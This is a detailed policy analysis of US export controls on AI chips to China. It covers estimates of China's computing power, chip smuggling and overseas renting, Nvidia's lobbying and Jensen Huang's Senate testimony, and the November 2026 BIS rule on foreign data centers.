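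The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since three million H200s would have more than three times the computing speed of everything Huawei makes in 2026. But actual H200 sales to China were far below three million.

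The Council also claims that even if Huawei raised its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still not reach half of Nvidia's output. This seems exaggerated. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's output in 2026 is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, so a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's total for that year. Nvidia's output is growing quickly, but not quickly enough to make the Council's claim true. The Council is still right that Huawei is far behind Nvidia in production.

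### How large is the computing gap?

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had produced, and uses company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates to divide them among owners. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total, while Google alone owned about 25 percent, or roughly five million H100 equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

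Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. China's share is higher than in the 5 percent estimate, which counts chips by who owns them rather than where they are. The customs estimate also came out half a year later and may include some smuggled chips. By either estimate, the United States has at least seven times as much AI computing power as China.

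Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that the site has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, gives 81,000 H100 equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The method relies on a model of how much electricity the visible cooling equipment can support, so the true number could be quite different, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to close a fourteenfold gap.

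These comparisons understate China's strength at inference. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as only about 220,000 H100 equivalents because the H20 computes slowly, but at $12,000 each, they amount to about 1.5 million chips. The H20 reads its memory slightly faster than the H100, so for answering one user at a time, they match about 1.8 million H100s.

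### Is the shortage one of chips or of money?

Chinese laboratories have described a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. The next month Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

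These statements are fairly credible because a company gains little by telling customers that its product is behind. However, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lacked computing power because of limited capital as well as US export restrictions. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

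Revenue differs even more. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without restrictions, then, Chinese companies would have bought far fewer chips than their American competitors.

The October order suggests that money was not the tighter limit by then, at least for the three companies that placed it, even if they expected to pay for only part of it. Money may matter more for smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, which have no online shop or messaging service to fund them.

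### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The answer depends on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese language models have lagged American ones by seven months on average, according to Time. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores, found that the best Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

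A small difference in scores can correspond to a delay of many months. Suppose the best American model answers 90 percent of a test correctly and the best Chinese model scores 6 percent lower, at 84.6 percent. The Chinese model then makes over 50 percent more mistakes. If American models passed 84.6 percent seven months earlier, the Chinese model is both 6 percent and seven months behind. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test, so the percentage gap shrinks as models improve, even if the delay stays the same.

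Still, the US lead narrowed in 2026. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, topped a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Moonshot AI's Kimi followed soon after, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said this showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off". Stanford researchers concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

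Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. This partly avoids the chip shortage, because a Chinese laboratory needs no chips to serve a company in Brazil that runs the model on its own computers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be useful for training.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters, or internal numbers, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. The amount of computation is feasible. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment. If each chip is half as fast as an H100 and runs at 30 percent of its top speed, 50,000 of them could train such a model on 15 trillion fragments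 in about 140 days. A model that uses only a twentieth of its parameters at a time, a common design, would take about a week. Keeping 50,000 chips working together is harder, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips.

By late November the outlook for China had worsened. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export restrictions, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation is training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs much less than discovering everything independently. If Chinese laboratories have relied on it heavily, their closeness to American models is weak evidence that they have enough chips.

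We also can't tell from the delay what the restrictions achieved, because nobody knows how close Chinese models would be without them. American companies already led before October 2022 and had more money throughout. A critic can point out that China is only seven months behind with a small fraction of America's computing power, so withholding chips has delayed it little. A supporter can answer that China might have caught up if it had equal access to chips. The supporter's case is somewhat stronger if we look beyond the single best model. Running a model for hundreds of millions of people also takes computing power, and the three companies' rush for inference cards shows the shortage most clearly there.

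### Would China's military go without chips?

Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's military did not need Nvidia's chips. He said the country already had plenty of computing capacity, and that its military would not rely on American technology because Washington could cut off the supply.

He is probably right about capacity. At the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of over a million H100s that companies had bought lawfully or made domestically. One percent of that is more than 10,000, which would be enough to run large models for thousands of officers and analysts and to train specialized models. No plausible restriction on new chips could reduce the supply below what a government needs for its highest priorities.

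But the security argument applies regardless of whose chips the military uses. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies had long sought AI to improve their offensive and defensive capabilities. These agencies can use whatever Chinese companies develop, and open-weight models are free to download. A chip shortage that slows Alibaba or DeepSeek therefore also limits the quality of the models available to the military, even if the military has all the chips it wants. Huang's reply addresses the 2022 notices' narrow concern about chips in military applications better than it addresses the later aim of preserving a national lead.

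### How much computing power do Chinese companies get anyway?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips become publicly known, allows for the chance that some allegations are false, and reaches a median estimate of about 530,000. A separate estimate from the Chinese side, which multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each was likely to sell in a year, gives about 700,000.

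Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power, or eight times the capacity of Horinger. The amount arriving illegally each year tripled between 2024 and 2025.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, a Bloomberg investigation suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. If either case turns out to be much smaller than alleged, the estimate based on diverted chips will fall considerably.

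Other researchers' estimates are similar. A 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents in total. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed from its model, so the three could share mistakes.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

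Nvidia long disputed that chip diversion was a problem. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers had bought $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months, the company said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Huang had argued that the servers weighed nearly two tons and were easy to track. Quartz reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, directly contradicted him.

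Chinese companies may also have bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials worried in June 2026 that companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers this way without a licence. The officials traced the gap to changes the administration had made in May 2025, and new guidance in June 2026 was meant to close it. The 2023 rules had already required a licence for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they took delivery, so it is unclear how many of these purchases were lawful. There seems to be no public estimate of how many there were.

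Renting is probably the largest of these sources and certainly the least well measured. Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips until the US rule of November 2026 limited the practice. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100 equivalents. The upper figure seems to include nearly all of US cloud companies' capacity that American laboratories do not rent, so the true amount must be much lower. In October the South China Morning Post put the figure at one million for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule and is now probably too high.

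| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully or made in China | about 1.2 million | to the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | to the end of 2025 |
| Rented abroad | about 1 million (range 670,000 to 9 million) | 2026 |
| Bought by foreign subsidiaries | unknown | |
| *US cloud companies, for comparison* | *about 16 million* | *chips sold since 2022* |

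The middle estimates for China add up to about 2.9 million, or roughly 14 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Smuggling and renting together more than double the computing power Chinese companies could use, but China is still far behind the United States. The 700,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards forecast for the end of 2027 would be a modest addition, with less than a third of the computing power that smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025.

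### Nvidia's customer checks and the price of a B300

Nvidia began to check its Asian customers more strictly in 2026, under pressure from Washington. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that the company had drawn up a list of approved buyers that excluded more than half of its earlier customers in the region. The checks focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Excluded companies could apply again if they made changes.

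On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was also telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Five people described the rule to the newspaper, according to Stan's (2026) *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and it covered only new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but argued in a statement that the United States could not win the AI race "unless America’s AI infrastructure wins worldwide".

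A 49 percent limit restricts the share of Chinese business but not the amount. A cloud company that doubles its capacity can also double what it rents to Chinese customers. Even so, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that one foreign provider expected the rule would "definitely hurt business". This suggests that some providers depended on Chinese companies for most of their revenue.

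The limit was soon out of date. After the US government issued its own rule in mid-November, some sellers of Nvidia chips refused to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese customers, CNBC reported (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). CNBC also found owners offering thousands of B300s for sale, and two people told it the chips had been meant for data centers serving Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Rental prices in Asia fell slightly as data centers looked for American customers instead.

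Buyers in China were paying more. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Racks hold different numbers of chips, so this doesn't give a price per chip, but earlier cases give an idea of the markup. In one, chips that cost $180 million from the manufacturer sold for $230 million in China. In another, the price rose from about $50 million to $103 million.

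These markups are evidence that the restrictions have an effect. If smuggling were easy and safe, dealers would compete until a B300 cost about the same in Shenzhen as in Singapore. A buyer who pays double gets half as much computing power for the money, and usually no repairs or support from Nvidia. Buyers still pay, which shows how much they prefer these chips to Huawei's or to weakened Nvidia cards.

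### Obsolete rules or poor enforcement?

Smuggling breaks the rules, so it is better evidence of weak enforcement than of outdated rules. Nvidia's list of approved buyers supports this reading. If closer checks could exclude more than half of the company's customers in the region in 2026, similar checks could presumably have excluded many of them in 2024. On this view, Washington should spend more on inspections and prosecutions, and sellers should vet their customers more closely. Lawful buyers in countries such as Malaysia would also face delays and refused orders.

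Renting chips abroad, however, broke no rule for years. Regulators wrote the 2022 and 2023 limits for chips that cross a border, but a laboratory in Hangzhou can train the same model on a chip in Malaysia. The rules were outdated in this respect, but the remedy is to extend them to renting, as the US government did in November, which would further reduce Nvidia's business with Chinese customers.

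The leaks would support looser rules only if they were so large that withholding chips no longer made much difference. The middle estimates don't show leaks that large. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay double for smuggled chips, or order millions of weakened cards, if they could already get all the computing power they needed. The high estimates would strengthen Nvidia's case, because 1.6 million smuggled H100 equivalents would exceed all lawful purchases and Chinese production combined.

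Loosening the rules later is also easier than undoing a sale. A cloud company can end a rental contract within weeks if policy changes, but a chip in a Chinese data center will keep working for years. This is a reason to treat renting more leniently than exports, provided the US government knows who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Without such records, outsiders can do little better than a range as wide as 670,000 to nine million.

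## How does the remark fit Nvidia's lobbying, and has Washington moved its way?

Washington moved Nvidia's way between July 2025 and January 2026 by reopening sales of the H20 and then the H200. It moved the other way after the October remark. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include a ban on stronger chips in the annual defense bill. None of this had changed the status of the RTX PRO 5500 by 5 December. There is no sign that the remark, which was probably a spokesperson's stock answer, influenced any decision.

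### Huang's meetings in Washington

Nvidia has relied heavily on Jensen Huang to make its case. The July 2025 blog post announcing the return of the H20 also mentioned that Huang had met President Trump that month. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), he met Trump again on 3 December 2025 and held a separate closed-door meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export restrictions. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

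The meetings may well have helped, but their timing is weak evidence of that, since the government also stood to collect 25 percent of the sales and Trump was bargaining with Beijing over trade. Despite Huang's access, Washington did not approve the B30A, the scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia had hoped to sell in China. Huang sits on Trump's council of science advisers. According to crypto.news, he was also among the chief executives who went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, on a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. Yet the H200s that Washington had approved were still not reaching Chinese customers that month.

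The National (2025) reported that Huang also used the December 2025 visit to press members of the Senate Banking Committee to drop a provision that would have limited sales to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of trying to kill the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia had dismissed the bill as unnecessary in September. Congress left the act out of the defense bill it passed that December.

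This was a smaller victory than it looks, because a month later BIS wrote much the same idea into its conditions for the H200. A regulation suits Nvidia better than the law it avoided, since an administration can change a regulation without a vote in Congress, but a later administration can also tighten it that way.

Republicans disagreed about Huang even then. Mike Rounds of South Dakota attended the meeting and was sympathetic. He said Nvidia would love to compete in China again some day but recognized that export controls mattered for national security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales.

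Huang was less willing to argue the case in public. In a Senate speech on 11 December 2025, Warren called on him to testify, as Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported. When she invited him to a committee hearing on AI in June 2026, he declined and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. He then had a private dinner with Republican senators, which Warren criticized in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee website. On 28 July he returned to Washington to calm worries about Chinese competition and open AI models, and met Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, according to Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

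Warren's objection to the private meetings is a good one, whether or not one supports the restrictions. Private dinners lack the safeguards of a hearing, where a witness speaks under oath, takes questions from opponents as well as friends, and gives answers that anyone can later check against the facts.

Lobbying budgets would reveal little about this campaign. US companies that lobby must file quarterly reports, but each report gives one total for all subjects, so spending on China rules can't be separated from spending on taxes, energy or other issues. The total also doesn't reflect how useful it is to have a chief executive who can get a meeting with the president.

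### One complaint for several audiences

In its October remark, Nvidia repeated a position it had held for well over a year. The table lists the remark alongside other statements by Huang and the company.

| Date | Audience | What Nvidia or Huang said |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Investors, on an earnings call | The restrictions had spurred innovation and scale in China, and protection at home would make Chinese chipmakers stronger abroad |
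| December 2025 | Reporters | American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips possible |
| June 2026 | The Associated Press | Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before the ban and was "competing just fine" |
| August 2026 | Investors, in a securities filing | Nvidia was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, which helped competitors win customers and developers |
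| September 2026 | Reporters, through a spokesperson | US companies faced "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports" |
| 20 October 2026 | Reporters | The US restrictions were "outdated" |
| 3 December 2026 | Senators, under oath | Older generations of American chips should compete abroad, if the government permits the sales |

Nvidia repeatedly cites the lost market and stronger Chinese rivals to both investors and reporters, but its tone varies. In another interview, Huang put Nvidia's share in China at "zero percent" and said that US policy "has already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. Nvidia is more careful in its securities filing, where it reports small H200 shipments rather than none and describes a market closed by two governments. The filing is the better guide to Nvidia's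 actual position because a company can face lawsuits over a misleading one.

How much Nvidia says about Beijing's role also depends on the audience. Investors need to know about Chinese import limits because those limits affect revenue. Lawmakers can do nothing about them, so a lobbyist has little reason to raise them. A senator who heard only Huang's case against the American rules could therefore overestimate what changing those rules would achieve.

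Huang has stressed American leadership to officials and lawmakers. His phrase "the best and the most and first" comes close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act, and he used it in the same month he was lobbying against the bill. The two are consistent if Nvidia already puts American buyers first, as it says it does. But in that case the law would have added little beyond paperwork and delay, which makes Nvidia's opposition harder to explain.

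Huang made a narrower request in December 2026 than he had a year earlier. His earlier phrase, "the most competitive chips possible", could include Nvidia's best chips. His later phrase, "older generations", excludes them and fits the H200 decision fairly well, since the H200 was one generation behind when Trump approved it.

The newer formula would also address the complaint that the limits stay fixed while chips improve. A rule that allowed sales of anything one generation old would loosen automatically each time Nvidia launched a new platform. Once Rubin replaces Blackwell at the top of the range, the B300 will be an older chip, although it has almost four times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200. Huang did not spell this out and may have had only the H200 in mind, but his testimony gives a better idea than the October remark of what Nvidia would put in place of the "outdated"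 rules.

### What Nvidia would gain

Nvidia does not count on data-center sales to China in its forecasts, so easing the export restrictions would add to expected revenue, and it would not face a shortfall if they stayed in place. The forecasts may include sales of the RTX PRO 5500, but the roughly 60,000 cards that buyers expected within four months would bring in only about $700 million.

The possible gain is larger than current sales suggest. In 2025, the H20 restriction cut Nvidia's forecast for one quarter by $8 billion. That amount would be about 6 percent of the $130 billion Nvidia expected for the quarter after November 2026. Nvidia also wants the 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China removed, but at summer 2026 sales levels that would save it at most about $225 million a quarter.

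While factory capacity is short, Nvidia's stronger commercial reason to keep lobbying is long-term. If supply catches up with demand around 2029, as Huawei's Xu Zhijun expects, Nvidia will need more customers, and it would rather Chinese engineers were still using CUDA than have to win them back.

Nvidia could also lose revenue in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have rented its chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than a year earlier. This greatly overstates the region's own purchases, because the subsidiary also handles some revenue from Taiwan and China. But if a tenth of it came from data centers that serve Chinese customers, that would be about $10 billion a year, nearly three times the most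 that H200 shipments to China could have brought in at their summer pace. Restrictions on renting could therefore cost Nvidia more than the H200 decision had earned it.

### The November rule on foreign data centers

BIS filed such a restriction on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is a 132-page interim final rule, so BIS put it into force before asking for comments.

Under the main provision, a company needs a licence to supply controlled AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. A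 Chinese start-up could rent a few hundred H200s without triggering the requirement, but training a leading model would take enough chips to trigger it.

BIS anticipated that operators might divide a large cluster among several buildings, so it adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company could still rent a little computing power at each of many unconnected sites. That might be enough for inference, but not for training a large model.

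The requirement also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

A second provision requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

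Nvidia got one thing it wanted when BIS formally removed most of the abandoned AI Diffusion rule. But the provision on the five countries brings back a good part of what the company disliked about that rule, since sellers again need permission to ship chips to friendly countries.

BIS (2026) explained that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use American chips remotely, and that the rule responded to an "evolving technological landscape". BIS and Nvidia therefore seem to agree that the old rules were out of date, but they disagree about how to change them. Nvidia wants to sell more in China, whereas BIS has updated the rules to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips further.

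The announcement also states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely point out that someone else wrote their rules. BIS may have disagreed with the policy, or the White House may have wanted to show that the decision came from higher up. The announcement gives no reason, but four days before the rule appeared, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that lawmakers were demanding more oversight of how the Commerce Department handled export policy.

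Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

Neither the October remark nor Huang's resignation is likely to have produced the rule, though it came less than four weeks after the remark and four days after the resignation. Officials could hardly have written 132 pages in four days, Congress had been considering a bill on the same subject in August, and Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected some of the changes. The scandal may have affected when the government published the rule or how strict the final version was, but there is no direct evidence of that.

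### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

Nvidia quickly began to apply the rule, warning customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, Morales reported on 17 November. The warning may also concern past business. In the rule, BIS makes assertions that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" about whether earlier arrangements to rent chips to Chinese companies were legal. A court might share the law firm's doubts, but if BIS is right, some operators broke the law before November without realizing it.

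By 26 November Nvidia had gone further. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with its chips, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Financial Times sources cited by TechSpot. Nvidia declined to comment. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) also reports the suspension, but both articles rely on the same Financial Times sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

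The four countries are among the five that now require a licence. Nvidia therefore could not lawfully have kept shipping to most local buyers, and the halt looks more like compliance than a choice to punish Chinese customers. It may also be temporary, because Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to follow the rule. An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the licence "while the 90-day clock is ticking".

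The halt affected Chinese companies within days. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to provide computing power to ByteDance. Two sources said some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project and that ByteDance might drop out. Some people in the industry had hoped that Huang's return to Nvidia would lead to milder enforcement, but the sources' views, as TechSpot reported them, give little reason to expect that.

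The rule applies to chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list and to related items that meet the same limits. The RTX PRO 5500 is outside those entries as long as BIS accepts it as a workstation product. If the card counted, about 2,500 would reach the 12 million threshold, and the 5,000 Weimob wants for its cluster would be twice that. As the rule stands, a Chinese company could apparently rent any number of RTX PRO 5500s in Malaysia, or buy them for use in China. BIS now counts total computing power in foreign data centers, as critics of the single-chip limits had wanted, but it includes only chips that were already restricted.

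### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed were reportedly worth $12 billion, according to Johnson. The affair matters for export policy because US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, and because it led Congress to scrutinize one of Nvidia's large customers in the region. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

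Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in the week of 23 November. Huang told senators that Trump had telephoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Despite this unusually strong support for the head of a private company, the administration restricted Nvidia's sales in November.

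On 3 December Huang finally testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators from both parties questioned him about the possible diversion of chips to China and his relationship with Trump, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Most important for export policy, he admitted that, "regretfully", he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He had not acknowledged this publicly before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

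The dates Huang gave are awkward for Nvidia. He said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. A month later, Nvidia told the press that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

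A strict reader could defend that sentence, because a customer who refuses an inspection may be hiding something else, and suspicion is not evidence. But Nvidia had been worried enough to stop selling to a very large customer, and readers of its July statement would not have guessed that. Warren went further at the hearing and accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

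Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and that diversion happened after server makers had bought the chips. When Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that their users were not his customers and that identifying them was a real problem. This is true, and it is why BIS now requires data centers and exporters to find out who those users are.

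He also told senators about Fleet Intelligence, a system Nvidia has developed to verify the identity and location of its chips. He conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. A voluntary system is of limited use against smugglers, since a buyer who plans to move chips to China will not run it. It could still help with customers who agree to it, because Nvidia would notice if some of their chips stopped reporting.

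Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, pressed Huang on why he wanted to sell chips to China at all if he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He replied that older generations of American technology should compete internationally if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". They disagree partly about whether an older chip is a weak one. The H200 came out before Blackwell, but on paper it is faster than anything Huawei sells.

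### Nvidia's critics and its allies

The politics had changed considerably since December 2025, when Huang could count on some Republicans to be receptive and many of the loudest complaints came from Democrats. By November 2026 many Republicans were signaling support for a bill with tighter export controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". He spoke of smuggling, middlemen and remote access, but did not say whether he considered licensed H200 sales part of the problem.

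The critics want different things. Warren objects to the sales themselves and criticizes the administration for permitting them. Scott's opening statement was mostly about companies that evade the rules, so stricter enforcement would satisfy his stated concerns but not Warren's. David Feith, who worked on technology and national security in the Trump White House and is now at the Hudson Institute, testified at the committee's June hearing that export controls are important to preserving American advantages in technology, economics and security (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

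Nvidia's main allies are in the executive branch. Trump approved the H200 and supported Huang in public, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had defended the January rule as good for American technology. But at the time of the hearing, the White House's position differed sharply from Nvidia's. A spokesperson, Matthew Middleton, told Mollman and Feldman that the most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies", and that this policy was not new.

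Middleton's claim of consistency is partly fair. The administration had kept the B300 from China throughout, and the H200 is not one of America's most advanced chips. But it had also banned the much weaker H20, then allowed it again three months later. According to its own officials, it had also loosened and then tightened the rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. These reversals would have made the policy hard to follow for anyone planning a data center.

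The congressional committee also wanted answers from the Commerce Department and authorized a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What the pending bills would do to the RTX PRO 5500

On the day of the hearing, Scott also agreed to let three export bills be added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is far more likely to pass than one voted on alone. Both houses still had to vote on the package, and Trump had to sign it.

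The most important of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks has championed. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses licences for the B300, but the act would make that policy a law, which the president could not change without Congress. The act would also stop Nvidia from selling the B300 to China as an "older" chip once Rubin is on the market. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028.

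Its effect on the RTX PRO 5500 would depend on what "Blackwell-class" means in the final text. The card belongs to the Blackwell generation, so a ban on that whole generation would cover it before commercial deliveries start in early 2027. The three companies' orders would then be worthless, and Nvidia would lose most of the roughly $8 billion it could earn from 700,000 cards by the end of 2027.

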